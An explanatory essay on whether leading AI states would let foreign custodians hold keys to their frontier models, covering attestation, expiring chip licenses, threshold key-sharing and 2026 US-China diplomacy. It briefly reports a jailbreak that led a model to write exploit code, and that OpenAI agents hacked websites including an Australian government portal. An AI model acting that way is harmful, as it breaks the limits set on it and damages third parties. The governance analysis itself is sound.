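# Why leading AI states might refuse to let outsiders hold keys to their models

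## What would it mean for outsiders to hold the keys to a country's AI model?

Under outside key custody, people who do not answer to a country hold some or all of the cryptographic keys needed to run an AI model built there. The idea is part of a wider discussion of treaties on advanced AI, and it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The home state is the country whose government or companies built the model and whose territory holds it. The custodian is the foreign government, group of governments or international body that holds a key. Frontier developers now work chiefly in the United States and China, so a custody treaty would mean little unless those two leading AI states accepted it. There is no public record of anyone formally asking them to. Their possible objections depend on what a custodian could do with a key, which depends largely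 on how the system is engineered.

### Why control a key instead of a file

A model of the kind behind today's chat assistants is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets their values and is the expensive part. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), training takes thousands of chips working in parallel, whereas around ten chips could run some of the best models of that time. One of the paper's examples is Llama 3 405B, whose weights Meta published for anyone to download. It has about 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is too much for the memory of a server with eight H100s, an AI chip widely used at the time, but it fits on a disk that anyone can buy.

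Anyone with the weights file, the software to read it and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists replication of the model among the consequences of stolen weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and nobody can recall a copy. An inspector would have almost no way to rule out a second copy.

When a model is encrypted, people have to guard the key rather than the file, because the file is unreadable without the key. A typical key is only 32 bytes long. The home state can keep the encrypted file in its own data center and copy it freely while all or part of the key is held abroad, which is why the idea appeals to people who design treaties.

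The home state's own developers had the weights in readable form when they trained the model, and if they kept a single readable copy, the state could run the model without the foreign key. To prevent this, custody would have to begin during training, on hardware that never releases readable weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips with roughly this property, which encrypt the weights before releasing them, possibly so that only specific other chips can decrypt them. For a model that already exists, outsiders would have to trust the home state's claim that it had kept no readable copy, or find an independent way to check.

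### How a key reaches a running model

Companies can already buy technology for releasing a key only when certain conditions are met. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, sells the hardware and documents the procedure for firms that want to run another company's model in their own data centers.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a process in which the model's owner encrypts the weights, signs the software that will run them and writes a policy specifying the software, hardware and settings required before the key is released. The key and the policy go to a key server. The operator of the machines then starts the approved software inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs code and holds secrets out of the operator's reach. The environment's memory is encrypted, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*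 claims that even an administrator with full privileges cannot read the weights by inspecting memory or scraping the disk.

Nobody can check remotely whether the operator has done all this just by looking, so the next step is attestation. A verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The machine returns a signed report of its processors, firmware and loaded software, with the nonce included so that the operator cannot reuse an earlier report that passed. The verifier compares the report with a list of approved values. Unexpected firmware or a disabled security feature ends the procedure, and NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* makes refusal the default whenever the report does not match. If it does match, the key server sends the key over a secure channel into the protected memory, where the software decrypts the weights and the model begins to answer requests.

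In this flow the key passes only once, at start-up. A custodian who wanted a continuing say would need an operating license, a signed permission that lets chips run for a set time and must then be renewed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a way to build this into the chip's circuitry. Each chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", each with a counter that starts at zero when the power comes on. The block issues a nonce, and the authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that nonce. A valid license raises the counter, and every operation lowers it. When the counter is at zero, the block stops a small but necessary part of the chip's work, such as addition or data routing. Petrie estimates that a block needs under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100.

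Petrie and colleagues regard a license that lapses as the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. The owner of the building controls what reaches the chips and could block a command to stop, but cannot forge the signature needed to renew a license.

This kind of license controls the chip, whichever model it runs. Petrie leaves licenses tied to particular model weights to future work. Controlling one model this way would require combining the license with encryption, so that the weights can be decrypted only on chips that also need license renewals.

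### Splitting a key among several holders

A treaty could divide the key among several holders instead of giving all of it to one foreign office. In a threshold scheme, or k-of-n scheme, n holders each have a share, and any k of them, but no fewer, can use the key together.

Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three parties should be able to recover it. The secret can be stored as the point where a straight line, such as y = 7 + 3x, crosses the vertical axis. The home state gets the height of the line at x = 1, which is 10. A foreign government gets the height at x = 2, which is 13, and an international body gets the height at x = 3, which is 16. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One party alone can't find the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems do the same with enormous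 numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the secret. They use curves instead of lines when recovering the secret takes more than two shares.

In this example, the home state cannot open its own model without help from one outsider, and the two outsiders together can rebuild the key without the home state, though they would still need the file. Changing k or n, or giving one party several shares, changes this balance, and much of the politics of custody is about that choice.

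Rebuilding a key also puts the whole key in one place for a moment, most naturally inside a protected chip. Licenses avoid this problem because each party can sign with its own key, and the chip checks that it has received enough valid signatures. Petrie recommends such a quorum of independent parties to guard against theft of the licensing keys.

### The four powers of a custodian

An outside custodian might be able to permit a run that could not otherwise happen, block one by refusing or not responding, restore access after the home state has lost its own key, and learn whatever the handling of requests reveals. Three arrangements are all called "holding a key", but they give the custodian very different combinations of these powers.

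| Arrangement | Permit | Deny | Recover | Observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed for every run | Yes, at each start | Yes, from the next start | Only if the custodian can supply the missing key or share | When the model starts, and on which hardware and software |
| Renewable operating license | Yes, for a set time | Yes, by not renewing | No, because a license decrypts nothing | How many chips need renewal, and how often |
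| Key held only for recovery | No | Not in normal operation | Yes | Nothing until someone needs the key |

The table assumes a single custodian. When there are several, a custodian may have the power to permit without the power to deny, or the reverse. Petrie and colleagues describe licenses that are valid with a signature from any one of a set of governments, so each government can permit but none can deny alone. They also describe licenses that need signatures from a majority or all of the governments. When all must sign, any one of them can deny, but permitting takes the whole set.

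No version of custody lets the custodian force a model to run. The operator can always shut down a workload or decline to start it, as NVIDIA acknowledges of its own system, so a home state could still switch off its own model even if the custodian objected.

The commercial design limits what a custodian can observe. NVIDIA requires a log of every attestation and key release but keeps prompts, responses, weights and keys out of it. A custodian who ran such a server would learn when and where the model starts, but nothing directly about what its users ask.

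Lost keys need to be recoverable. Petrie notes that if an attacker destroyed every key that signs licenses, the chips would stop for good, and he suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places. Recovery is also risky, though it looks like the mildest row of the table. A custodian who holds a complete recovery key and obtains the encrypted file can read the model, so it would be safer for the home state to hand over only a share of the key.

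### What people have built and proposed

Of these mechanisms, only commercial key release is in ordinary use, and its documentation is recent. NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions* is dated 1 June 2026. NVIDIA offers the design to frontier model developers who want to place their newest systems on customers' premises. The *Confidential Inference Paper* from Anthropic, which develops Claude, sets out principles for a similar system that can protect users' data, the model's weights or both.

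The procedure would be much the same if the key server were in Geneva, but the roles would change. In NVIDIA's commercial arrangement, the model's owner holds the keys as protection from the people running the machines. Under outside custody, the home state would have both the model and the machines, and an outsider would hold the key. The hardware would also have to withstand a much stronger adversary, a government with its own laboratories and physical possession of the chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough for that. Even Petrie's off-switch is meant mainly to stop a covert private project with about a billion dollars, and he treats a state with physical access to the chips as the more ambitious case.

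Attestation raises a further problem of trust, because the company that made a chip may also check the chip's report. In NVIDIA's design, the verifier may pass the evidence to a service run by NVIDIA or Intel. A Chinese official would then be relying on an American firm's word about what a machine is running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says it "may be feasible" to move the authority to approve a chip's software from the vendor to a chosen verifier by revoking cryptographic keys.

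The simplest proposal written with treaties in mind binds a model's weights to particular chips. Each chip has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which is needed to decrypt it. Scher and Thiergart suggest encrypting the weights with the public keys of the chips that will run the model, so that the file is useless anywhere else and inspectors know where the model can operate. On its own, this method doesn't give outsiders a key. Scher and Thiergart also warn that it is unlikely to survive physical attacks that extract a chip's private key, unless designers harden the chips substantially. This weakness is especially important here because the home state would have the chips in its own buildings.

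Scher and Thiergart also describe an arrangement that divides the model instead of the key. One data center holds some of the weights, another holds the rest, and the model runs only when both take part. A country could do most of the computation unmonitored while a single internationally monitored site handled a small but indispensable piece, such as one layer of the network. Whoever controlled that site could stop the model from running, unless the home state could train a substitute for the missing piece. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the technique is one to five years from being ready.

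The proposal closest to custody by states is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues developed for ARIA, a British public funder of research. It would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks or enforces agreed rules on everything going in and out. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), describes who would control the rules. Every member of a group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, would have to sign any new set of rules, and the manufacturer would build their public keys into the device. Each update would expire after a limited time, such as three months, and a device that had received neither a new update nor an extension would lock down or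 fall back on a more restrictive set of basic rules. Aarne and Petrie also consider k-of-n voting, in which a set number of signatures from a larger membership would be enough.

In this design, governments sign rules and licenses for chips but do not hold the key to anyone's model. They could still gain something very like custody. If a model can run only on certain chips, and those chips run only while several governments keep signing, the governments can stop the model without a decryption key. The design exists only on paper. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues warned that strong physical security and good verification protocols could take several years, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates the approach as needing research and development.

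Joint approval could also be required before a model is trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses chips that would begin a training run only after all parties had cryptographically approved the workload. This would let each party block the training run but give it no control over the finished weights.

None of these plans would give a foreign state or an international body a share of the key that decrypts another country's finished frontier model. No known published proposal would do exactly that, but the literature is young and scattered, so one may exist.

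## What have the leading AI states said about outside control of their models?

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has taken a public position on letting outsiders hold keys to its country's models. Both have said a good deal about related questions, such as whether an international body should regulate frontier models and whether the two countries should slow down together. They made most of these statements in the autumn of 2026, when governments debated AI at the United Nations and President Donald Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

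### The American position

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" on AI. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, repeated the phrase at the Security Council the next day. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he supported international dialogue but said that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator". He wanted each country to legislate for its own people. Kratsios spoke of "superintelligence", which is now the Trump administration's word for AI in general, so his remarks cover today's models as well as future ones.

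He called the United States "the leader in frontier superintelligence", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He argued that it had already acted to keep development safe, so rapid progress was no reason for a pause or for new global structures. The actions he listed were all domestic, including work with frontier developers on testing new capabilities, and clearinghouses for coordinating repairs to security flaws.

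Kratsios's statement is probably the closest thing on record to an official American view of custody. A custodian who can stop a model from running has more power over it than a regulator who writes standards, so an administration that rejects the regulator would presumably reject the custodian too. That inference is strong for a UN body but weaker for a small treaty with one or two chosen governments, which his words do not clearly cover.

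Trump came closer to that case at the end of the Washington summit. He told reporters that he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more, perhaps a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and said the country would not be "putting on brakes". He did not explain what opening up would involve. A share of a key could give Chinese officials a say in whether an American model ran, though it would not by itself let them read the model. A president who refuses to slow down for China is unlikely to grant them that say.

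David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, raised a more practical objection a week before the summit. American negotiators liked to say "trust, but verify" about Cold War arms agreements with the Soviet Union, but Sacks told Fox News that with China and AI, "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) also quotes his claim that China had "already rejected" slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Sacks was arguing against a slowdown, but his point also applies to custody, because attestation can't rule out a readable copy on machines that China never enrolled. An American official who shares his view would expect custody to bind the United States but not China.

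Trump returned to the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November, in a speech to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He still said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation' of AI* (2026) notes his repeated warning that wide-reaching international governance could hold the country back in its race with China.

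The objection is to foreign control of frontier models, not to government control in general. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a "de-facto licensing regime" in which American officials use export controls, the rules on what companies may supply to foreigners, to decide which American models are released to the public and which only to approved users. If that description is right, the US government already exercises something like a custodian's power to permit and deny, through law instead of cryptography.

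### The Chinese position

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, spoke at the same Security Council meeting as Kratsios and took nearly the opposite position. He said the UN had an important role in balancing AI's potential with its dangers, and he called for a "consensus-based global governance framework" soon. He also accused certain major powers of trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly, and called AI a shared asset of all humanity.

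China could support a "consensus-based" framework without risking a rule it had not accepted, because any member of a body that works by consensus can block a decision it dislikes. Support for such a framework therefore doesn't show openness to international control. Fu's proposals, as The Irish Times reports them, concerned coordinating development strategies, governance and technical standards. A government can agree to all of that while still keeping every key to its own models.

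The same is true of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, China's main institutional project. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi promoted it at the 2025 summit in South Korea as a body that could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". China launched the organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. An opinion article in The Brussels Times describes it as centered on open-source models and the Global South. Setting rules and spreading technology is very different from holding members' keys, and a body that China founded and may host in Shanghai would be a poor example of outside control over China.

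Chinese officials have been much less receptive to proposals to slow down. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to "pace" the development of frontier models. He wrote that global pacing would need China's cooperation, and he also asked the United States to keep restricting China's purchases of advanced chips. Two days later China's foreign ministry warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay's approach a "Cold War playbook".

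These replies object more to the containment attached to Amodei's proposal than to the idea of joint safety rules. Others close to the Chinese government left room for talks. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. Yuyuantantian, an account linked to Chinese state media, said that before substantive discussions began, the United States would have to show that its safety rules worked equally well on its own companies. As the Associated Press reported these exchanges, each side was asking for proof of the other's good faith, which Sacks thought China could not supply.

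### Does China's openness extend to weights or keys?

Foreigners already have more access to the weights of Chinese models than to those of American ones, because Chinese developers have typically published their weights while most American frontier developers keep theirs secret. MacCarthy lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Perplexity among the American companies that use Chinese models.

Publishing weights is nearly the reverse of accepting custody, though. A company in California that downloads a Chinese model gets a readable copy but no influence over what anyone in China does with the original. A custodian would have that influence and, under a well-designed scheme, would not have a readable copy. Custody is also pointless for a published model, because nobody can lock a file that thousands of people have already saved. So we can infer little from the long Chinese practice of open release about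 whether China would share the keys to a model it had decided to keep closed.

MacCarthy wrote in July 2026 that China was moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users. He attributes this to a fear that the United States could use the models to attack Chinese networks. This is a commentator's account of a policy still taking shape, so it deserves some caution, especially as Fu was still urging other countries to promote open-source AI in September. The restriction is compatible with Fu's position if it applies only to the most capable models, which are the ones that matter for custody.

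The Chinese statements described here cover rules, standards, dialogue and open-source cooperation, but not letting foreigners hold the weights or keys of a closed Chinese model. If the security fears that MacCarthy reports are real, they make refusal more likely, since a government that restricts access to a system because it fears attack would want a very good reason to give a foreign official a role in running it.

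### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed at a May 2026 summit in Beijing that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post reported. Little happened over the summer. The first session took place shortly before the September summit, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

At the Washington summit, the US and Chinese governments agreed to continue their dialogue, with another exchange by November, and to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House set out both commitments in a fact sheet, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed them. Some observers compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would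 justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

The results of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November are less clear, because the two governments described them differently. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that, in the Chinese account, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI. Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the ministry's text.

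The American version came mostly from spoken remarks. On 20 November, one day after his speech against globalist regulation, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when they would come or how they would apply, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

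Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a further understanding about weapons the same day. He told CNBC that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first phrase covers far more than the second, and Bessent did not say which the leaders had agreed to. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that he insisted American developers must keep their lead. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks contains the military understanding. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

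None of these measures lets one country permit, deny or observe the running of the other's models. Each government chooses what to send through an incident channel, and a promise to involve humans in military decisions concerns each state's own conduct. Nobody has published any text for the "joint guardrails", so they could go further, but Trump's condition about lost value suggests something modest.

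Trump rejected global regulation and accepted joint guardrails within two days, which suggests that he objects less to a bilateral deal than to a universal institution. The United States might therefore be slightly more likely to accept a custody treaty if it were a reciprocal deal with China than if a UN agency ran it. But his remark about not opening up to a rival counts heavily against both.

### The states that want more international control

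Many other governments find the American position unacceptable. According to The Irish Times, in September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, called for international controls on frontier models, and more than 20 leaders endorsed the call. They asked for mandatory, independent safety tests before developers deploy new models and for international reporting of safety incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when models crossed certain capability levels.

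Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested that the UN treat AI somewhat as it treated climate change, with a framework convention on safeguards. Under such a treaty, states accept general obligations first and negotiate detailed rules later. He added that the world might need an institution to set common technical standards for AI, as existing bodies do in other fields.

The case for these proposals is stronger than the American replies suggest. Kratsios told other countries to regulate for their own people, but a national law has limited reach over a model that a company builds and tests abroad. In 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal. Australia could regulate AI use at home and still have no means of inspecting an American developer's systems before such an incident.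 At the Security Council, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged international cooperation and said that no single actor should dominate the technology.

Even so, the Norwegian-Finnish proposal would not give outsiders custody of models. Independent testers need to question a model, and perhaps examine it closely on the developer's premises, but they do not need to hold the key afterwards. An institution that convenes states when a model crosses a threshold does not give them the power to lock that model. The endorsements therefore do not show support for foreign key-holders.

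The other difficulty is that neither the United States nor China signed. The United States opposes the whole approach, and China stayed out despite its support for a UN framework. Most of the countries asking for control over frontier models do not build them. Some also work closely with the United States on the same technology. Singapore was one of nine partners that joined the United States on 15 November in a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. American officials are evidently willing to make international arrangements about AI when they choose the members and the technology stays protected.

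### Why a leader and a follower want different rules

A state's view of its place in the race affects what it could lose from an agreement. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China, the low end of Trump's estimate, and both countries agree to stop development for six months. If both comply, the gap is still 12 months when they restart, but if China secretly continues, it shrinks to six. A mutual stop therefore preserves the leader's advantage only if the leader can verify it, which is why Sacks's objection matters so much on the American side.

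The article in The Brussels Times argues that an agreement that succeeded in slowing both China and the United States would put China at a disadvantage, because it would freeze the race while the Americans were still ahead. According to the article, China is narrowing the gap in models and adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, so it would be accepting limits just as these strengths began to make a difference. A state that expects to overtake its rival has even more reason to refuse such an agreement than one that expects to stay behind.

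Outside custody can apply to models that already exist, so it could take away a lead that a state already has. A treaty might require a foreign key for every model above a fixed level of capability when only the best American models had reached that level and China's were about a year behind. Until China's caught up, every locked model would be American, and a custodian who withheld a key would push the United States back to older systems while China's best models ran freely. Trump has said repeatedly that whoever wins the AI race "wins", and a president who believes that would find even a short interruption hard to accept.

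China's incentives under the same treaty would change as its models improved. In the first year it could support custody without giving up control of its own models, and might gain some influence over American ones. Once its models approached the treaty's capability threshold, it would face the same loss of control. A treaty that locked each country's best model, whatever its level, would spread the burden more evenly from the start, though the leading country would still be risking the more valuable model. All of this is inferred from incentives, since neither government has commented on such a treaty.

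Incentives alone don't determine policy. Amodei and Trump both believe that the United States is ahead, but they disagree about what to do with the lead. Amodei wants to keep it as large as possible through export controls and use it to buy time for safety, while Trump wants to speed up development. The heads of several other developers, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, endorsed Amodei's call, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg resisted it. An American government that listened to Amodei could change its view of joint controls without changing its estimate of the lead.

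### How far the record reaches on key custody

The evidence for refusal depends on who would hold the keys. The Trump administration has rejected global governance so broadly that giving a UN agency keys to American models would contradict its stated policy. A Chinese key-holder would conflict with Trump's refusal to open up to a rival, although he was not asked about keys. The statements above do not show whether Washington would refuse a key-holder from an allied country, and its willingness to sign technology agreements with allies makes that case harder to predict.

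There is less evidence about China's position. Beijing supports UN governance, but that does not show whether it would let a UN body hold a key. Its demand for a consensus-based framework suggests that it would at least want a veto over the terms. Given its complaints about containment and "digital hegemony", it is very unlikely to accept an American key-holder, but this too is a judgment, since nobody is known to have made such a request.

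## Could a foreign key-holder switch a country's model off?

Under most versions of custody, a foreign key-holder could switch the model off without having to send a command. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes a kill switch as the power to disable or degrade a system by cutting off the access or updates it needs to keep running. The paper is about American cloud and AI services that other countries buy. If outsiders held the keys to a leading AI state's model, that state would face the same risk with its own model.

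### Refusal, delay and absence

A custodian can shut a model down by refusing to release its key, but how quickly this works depends on the design. If machines need the key only at start-up, copies of the model that are already running carry on after the refusal. A machine that restarts after a fault, a power cut or a software update cannot load the model again. A large service runs on thousands of machines, and some of them are always restarting, so the home state would lose capacity over days or weeks. It also could not add machines to meet a sudden rise in demand, which a crisis would probably bring.

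If a model runs on a renewable license, the custodian can stop it without refusing a renewal. It can say it is studying the request, ask for another document or leave the message unanswered until the license runs out. The officials responsible never sign a shutdown order, and they can blame procedure afterwards. Responsibility was disputed in a similar way after the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, who reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email. Chavez recounts that Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had disconnected Khan, then corrected its testimony after reports that the company had warned the court to cut him off or lose the service entirely. A home state whose license had lapsed might find it just as hard to prove who had done what.

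A custodian may also be willing but unable to approve a request. Its staff could lose their share of the key, a court could forbid them to deal with the home state, or a coup could remove the government they answer to. In a war, an enemy might cause such a failure deliberately, since an office in a neutral country is likely to be an easier target than a guarded data center. In all these cases, the chips in the data center stop because they receive no valid approval, just as they would if the custodian had refused.

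Designers can't solve this problem by letting the model run whenever the custodian doesn't respond, because the home state could then block the custodian's messages and run the model without its consent. A lock that prevents this will also stop an honest home state from using the model whenever the custodian doesn't respond.

Sometimes the threat of a cutoff is enough. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed barring American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank, which would have cut it off from the dollar. The next day, according to Chavez, MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its license and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalized the measure. MBaer was already in trouble with its own regulator, and a large country is much sturdier than a small bank. Still, hospitals and companies that relied on a model might start to leave it as soon as a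 renewal looked doubtful.

### How license length sets the warning time

The length of a license determines how long a model can keep running after the last approval. Suppose the home state renews only when a license expires, and the custodian decides at a random moment to stop signing. On average, half of the current license will remain, which is 12 hours for a 24-hour license and 45 days for a 90-day license. If the custodian decides just before the license expires, the home state could have almost no time left.

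Renewing early gives more protection. If the home state renews a 90-day license every day, it always has at least 89 days left. If it renews a 24-hour license every hour, it has at least 23 hours. In 23 hours, a government could call the custodian and move its most important services onto an older model. In 89 days, it could negotiate, put pressure on the custodian's government, prepare a replacement and perhaps start attacking the lock.

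The delay also limits the custodian. If the home state used its model for something the treaty prohibited and the custodian stopped signing licenses, the model could keep running for up to 90 days. That might be tolerable for a slow offense, such as a long weapons project, but a cyberattack may take an afternoon, so even a 24-hour license could expire too late to stop it. A longer license gives the home state more warning but makes the custodian wait longer, so no length gives both what they want.

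A long license may also give less warning than it appears. In Petrie's design for security blocks, the counter that records the remaining allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on. A home state with 89 days left would therefore need new signatures immediately after a blackout. Generators would reduce the danger, but an enemy who could cut the power while the custodian was out of reach would eliminate the 89 days of warning. Engineers could design the chip to store its allowance through a power cut, but this would add another part that a dishonest home state could tamper with.

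### How many refusals stop a model

Several custodians are safer for the home state than one, because the key can be set up so that no single refusal blocks it. In a k-of-n scheme, where k of the n holders must agree, n − k + 1 refusals block the key because only k − 1 holders are left. With five holders, two refusals block the key under a 4-of-5 rule, and three block it under a 3-of-5 rule.

Suppose the home state is one of the five key-holders and always consents, while each of the four outsiders independently refuses with probability 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration. Under the 4-of-5 rule, the model runs if at most one outsider refuses. The probability of no refusals is 0.8⁴, or 0.4096, and the probability of exactly one is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³, also 0.4096. The model therefore runs with probability 0.8192 and stays off with probability 0.1808, or about 18%.

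Under the 3-of-5 rule, the model stays off only if three or four outsiders refuse. The probability of that is 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴, or about 2.7%. Lowering the threshold from four keys to three makes a shutdown nearly seven times less likely.

Most of this improvement disappears if the outsiders act together. Suppose three of them belong to an alliance that makes a single decision, again refusing with probability 0.2, while the fourth still decides independently. The alliance has enough shares to block approval under either rule, but the fourth outsider does not. Both rules therefore fail 20% of the time.

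| Rule | Refusals that stop the model | Outsiders who must agree | Chance of a stop if all four decide separately | Chance of a stop if three form a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-5 | 1 | 4 | 59% | 36% |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 3 | 18% | 20% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 2 | 2.7% | 20% |
| 2-of-5 | 4 | 1 | 0.16% | 4% |

A home state that bargained to reduce the threshold from four to three would gain nothing against such a bloc. It would do better to consider which custodians vote together. Members of the European Union often coordinate their foreign policy, and small countries may follow the same powerful neighbor, so five custodians may make only two or three independent decisions. A bloc helps the home state only under the unanimous rule, because three separate chances of a refusal become one.

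The risk also depends on how often the custodians decide. If they decided afresh at each 90-day renewal, about four times a year, and the outsiders decided separately, the chance of at least one blocked renewal in a year would be about 55% under the 4-of-5 rule and 10% under the 3-of-5 rule. With daily renewals, it would be close to certain under both. Governments do not reconsider such things every day, so it makes more sense to read 0.2 as the chance that a custodian refuses in a particular dispute. Even then, a single number does not show the main danger, which is that refusals would be rare in quiet years and much more common during a war that the custodians opposed, when the home state would most want its model.

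The home state could protect itself by insisting on a low threshold, but other countries might then see little point in the arrangement. If it holds one of the five keys, it needs one friend's consent under a 2-of-5 rule and two friends' consent under a 3-of-5 rule. Even under the 3-of-5 rule, the other two outsiders could never stop it if it had two allies who always consented. China would hardly regard an American model as locked if the United States needed only Britain and Japan to unlock it, and the United States would object in the same way to a Chinese model that China could unlock with Russia and Pakistan. A threshold high enough to satisfy the rival would give the rival's friends a real chance of blocking the home state's use of its own model.

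A threshold of two would also let any two outsiders who obtained the encrypted file rebuild a shared decryption key and read the model.

### The order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

No treaty custodian has withheld the key to a frontier model. The closest recorded case was in June 2026, when the United States cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were built on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations that used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Before the order, organizations in more than 15 countries had access to Mythos, including some in health care, power and water, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US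 AI models* (2026).

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic, under the export-control laws, to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans.

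The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found they could prompt Fable to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In his letter, Lutnick raised the fear that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could use the models for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), which cites Reuters' account of the letter.

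The two sides disagree about whether this justified a shutdown. David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive had refused a request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", a remark quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that other models on the market could find the same weaknesses. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the code that exploited the single flaw. Anthropic was defending its own product, but about 80 cybersecurity leaders also asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that the order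 had taken good tools away from defenders.

Britain had a particular reason to be upset. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was one of only a handful of organizations with access to both models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The order reportedly reached the institute while it was still evaluating them, according to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. The testers had been invited by Anthropic and worked for one of America's closest allies. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model until a foreign government switched it off. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* cites a Telegraph report in which a source close to Trump gave Britain "zero chance"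 of an exemption, though that account is contested.

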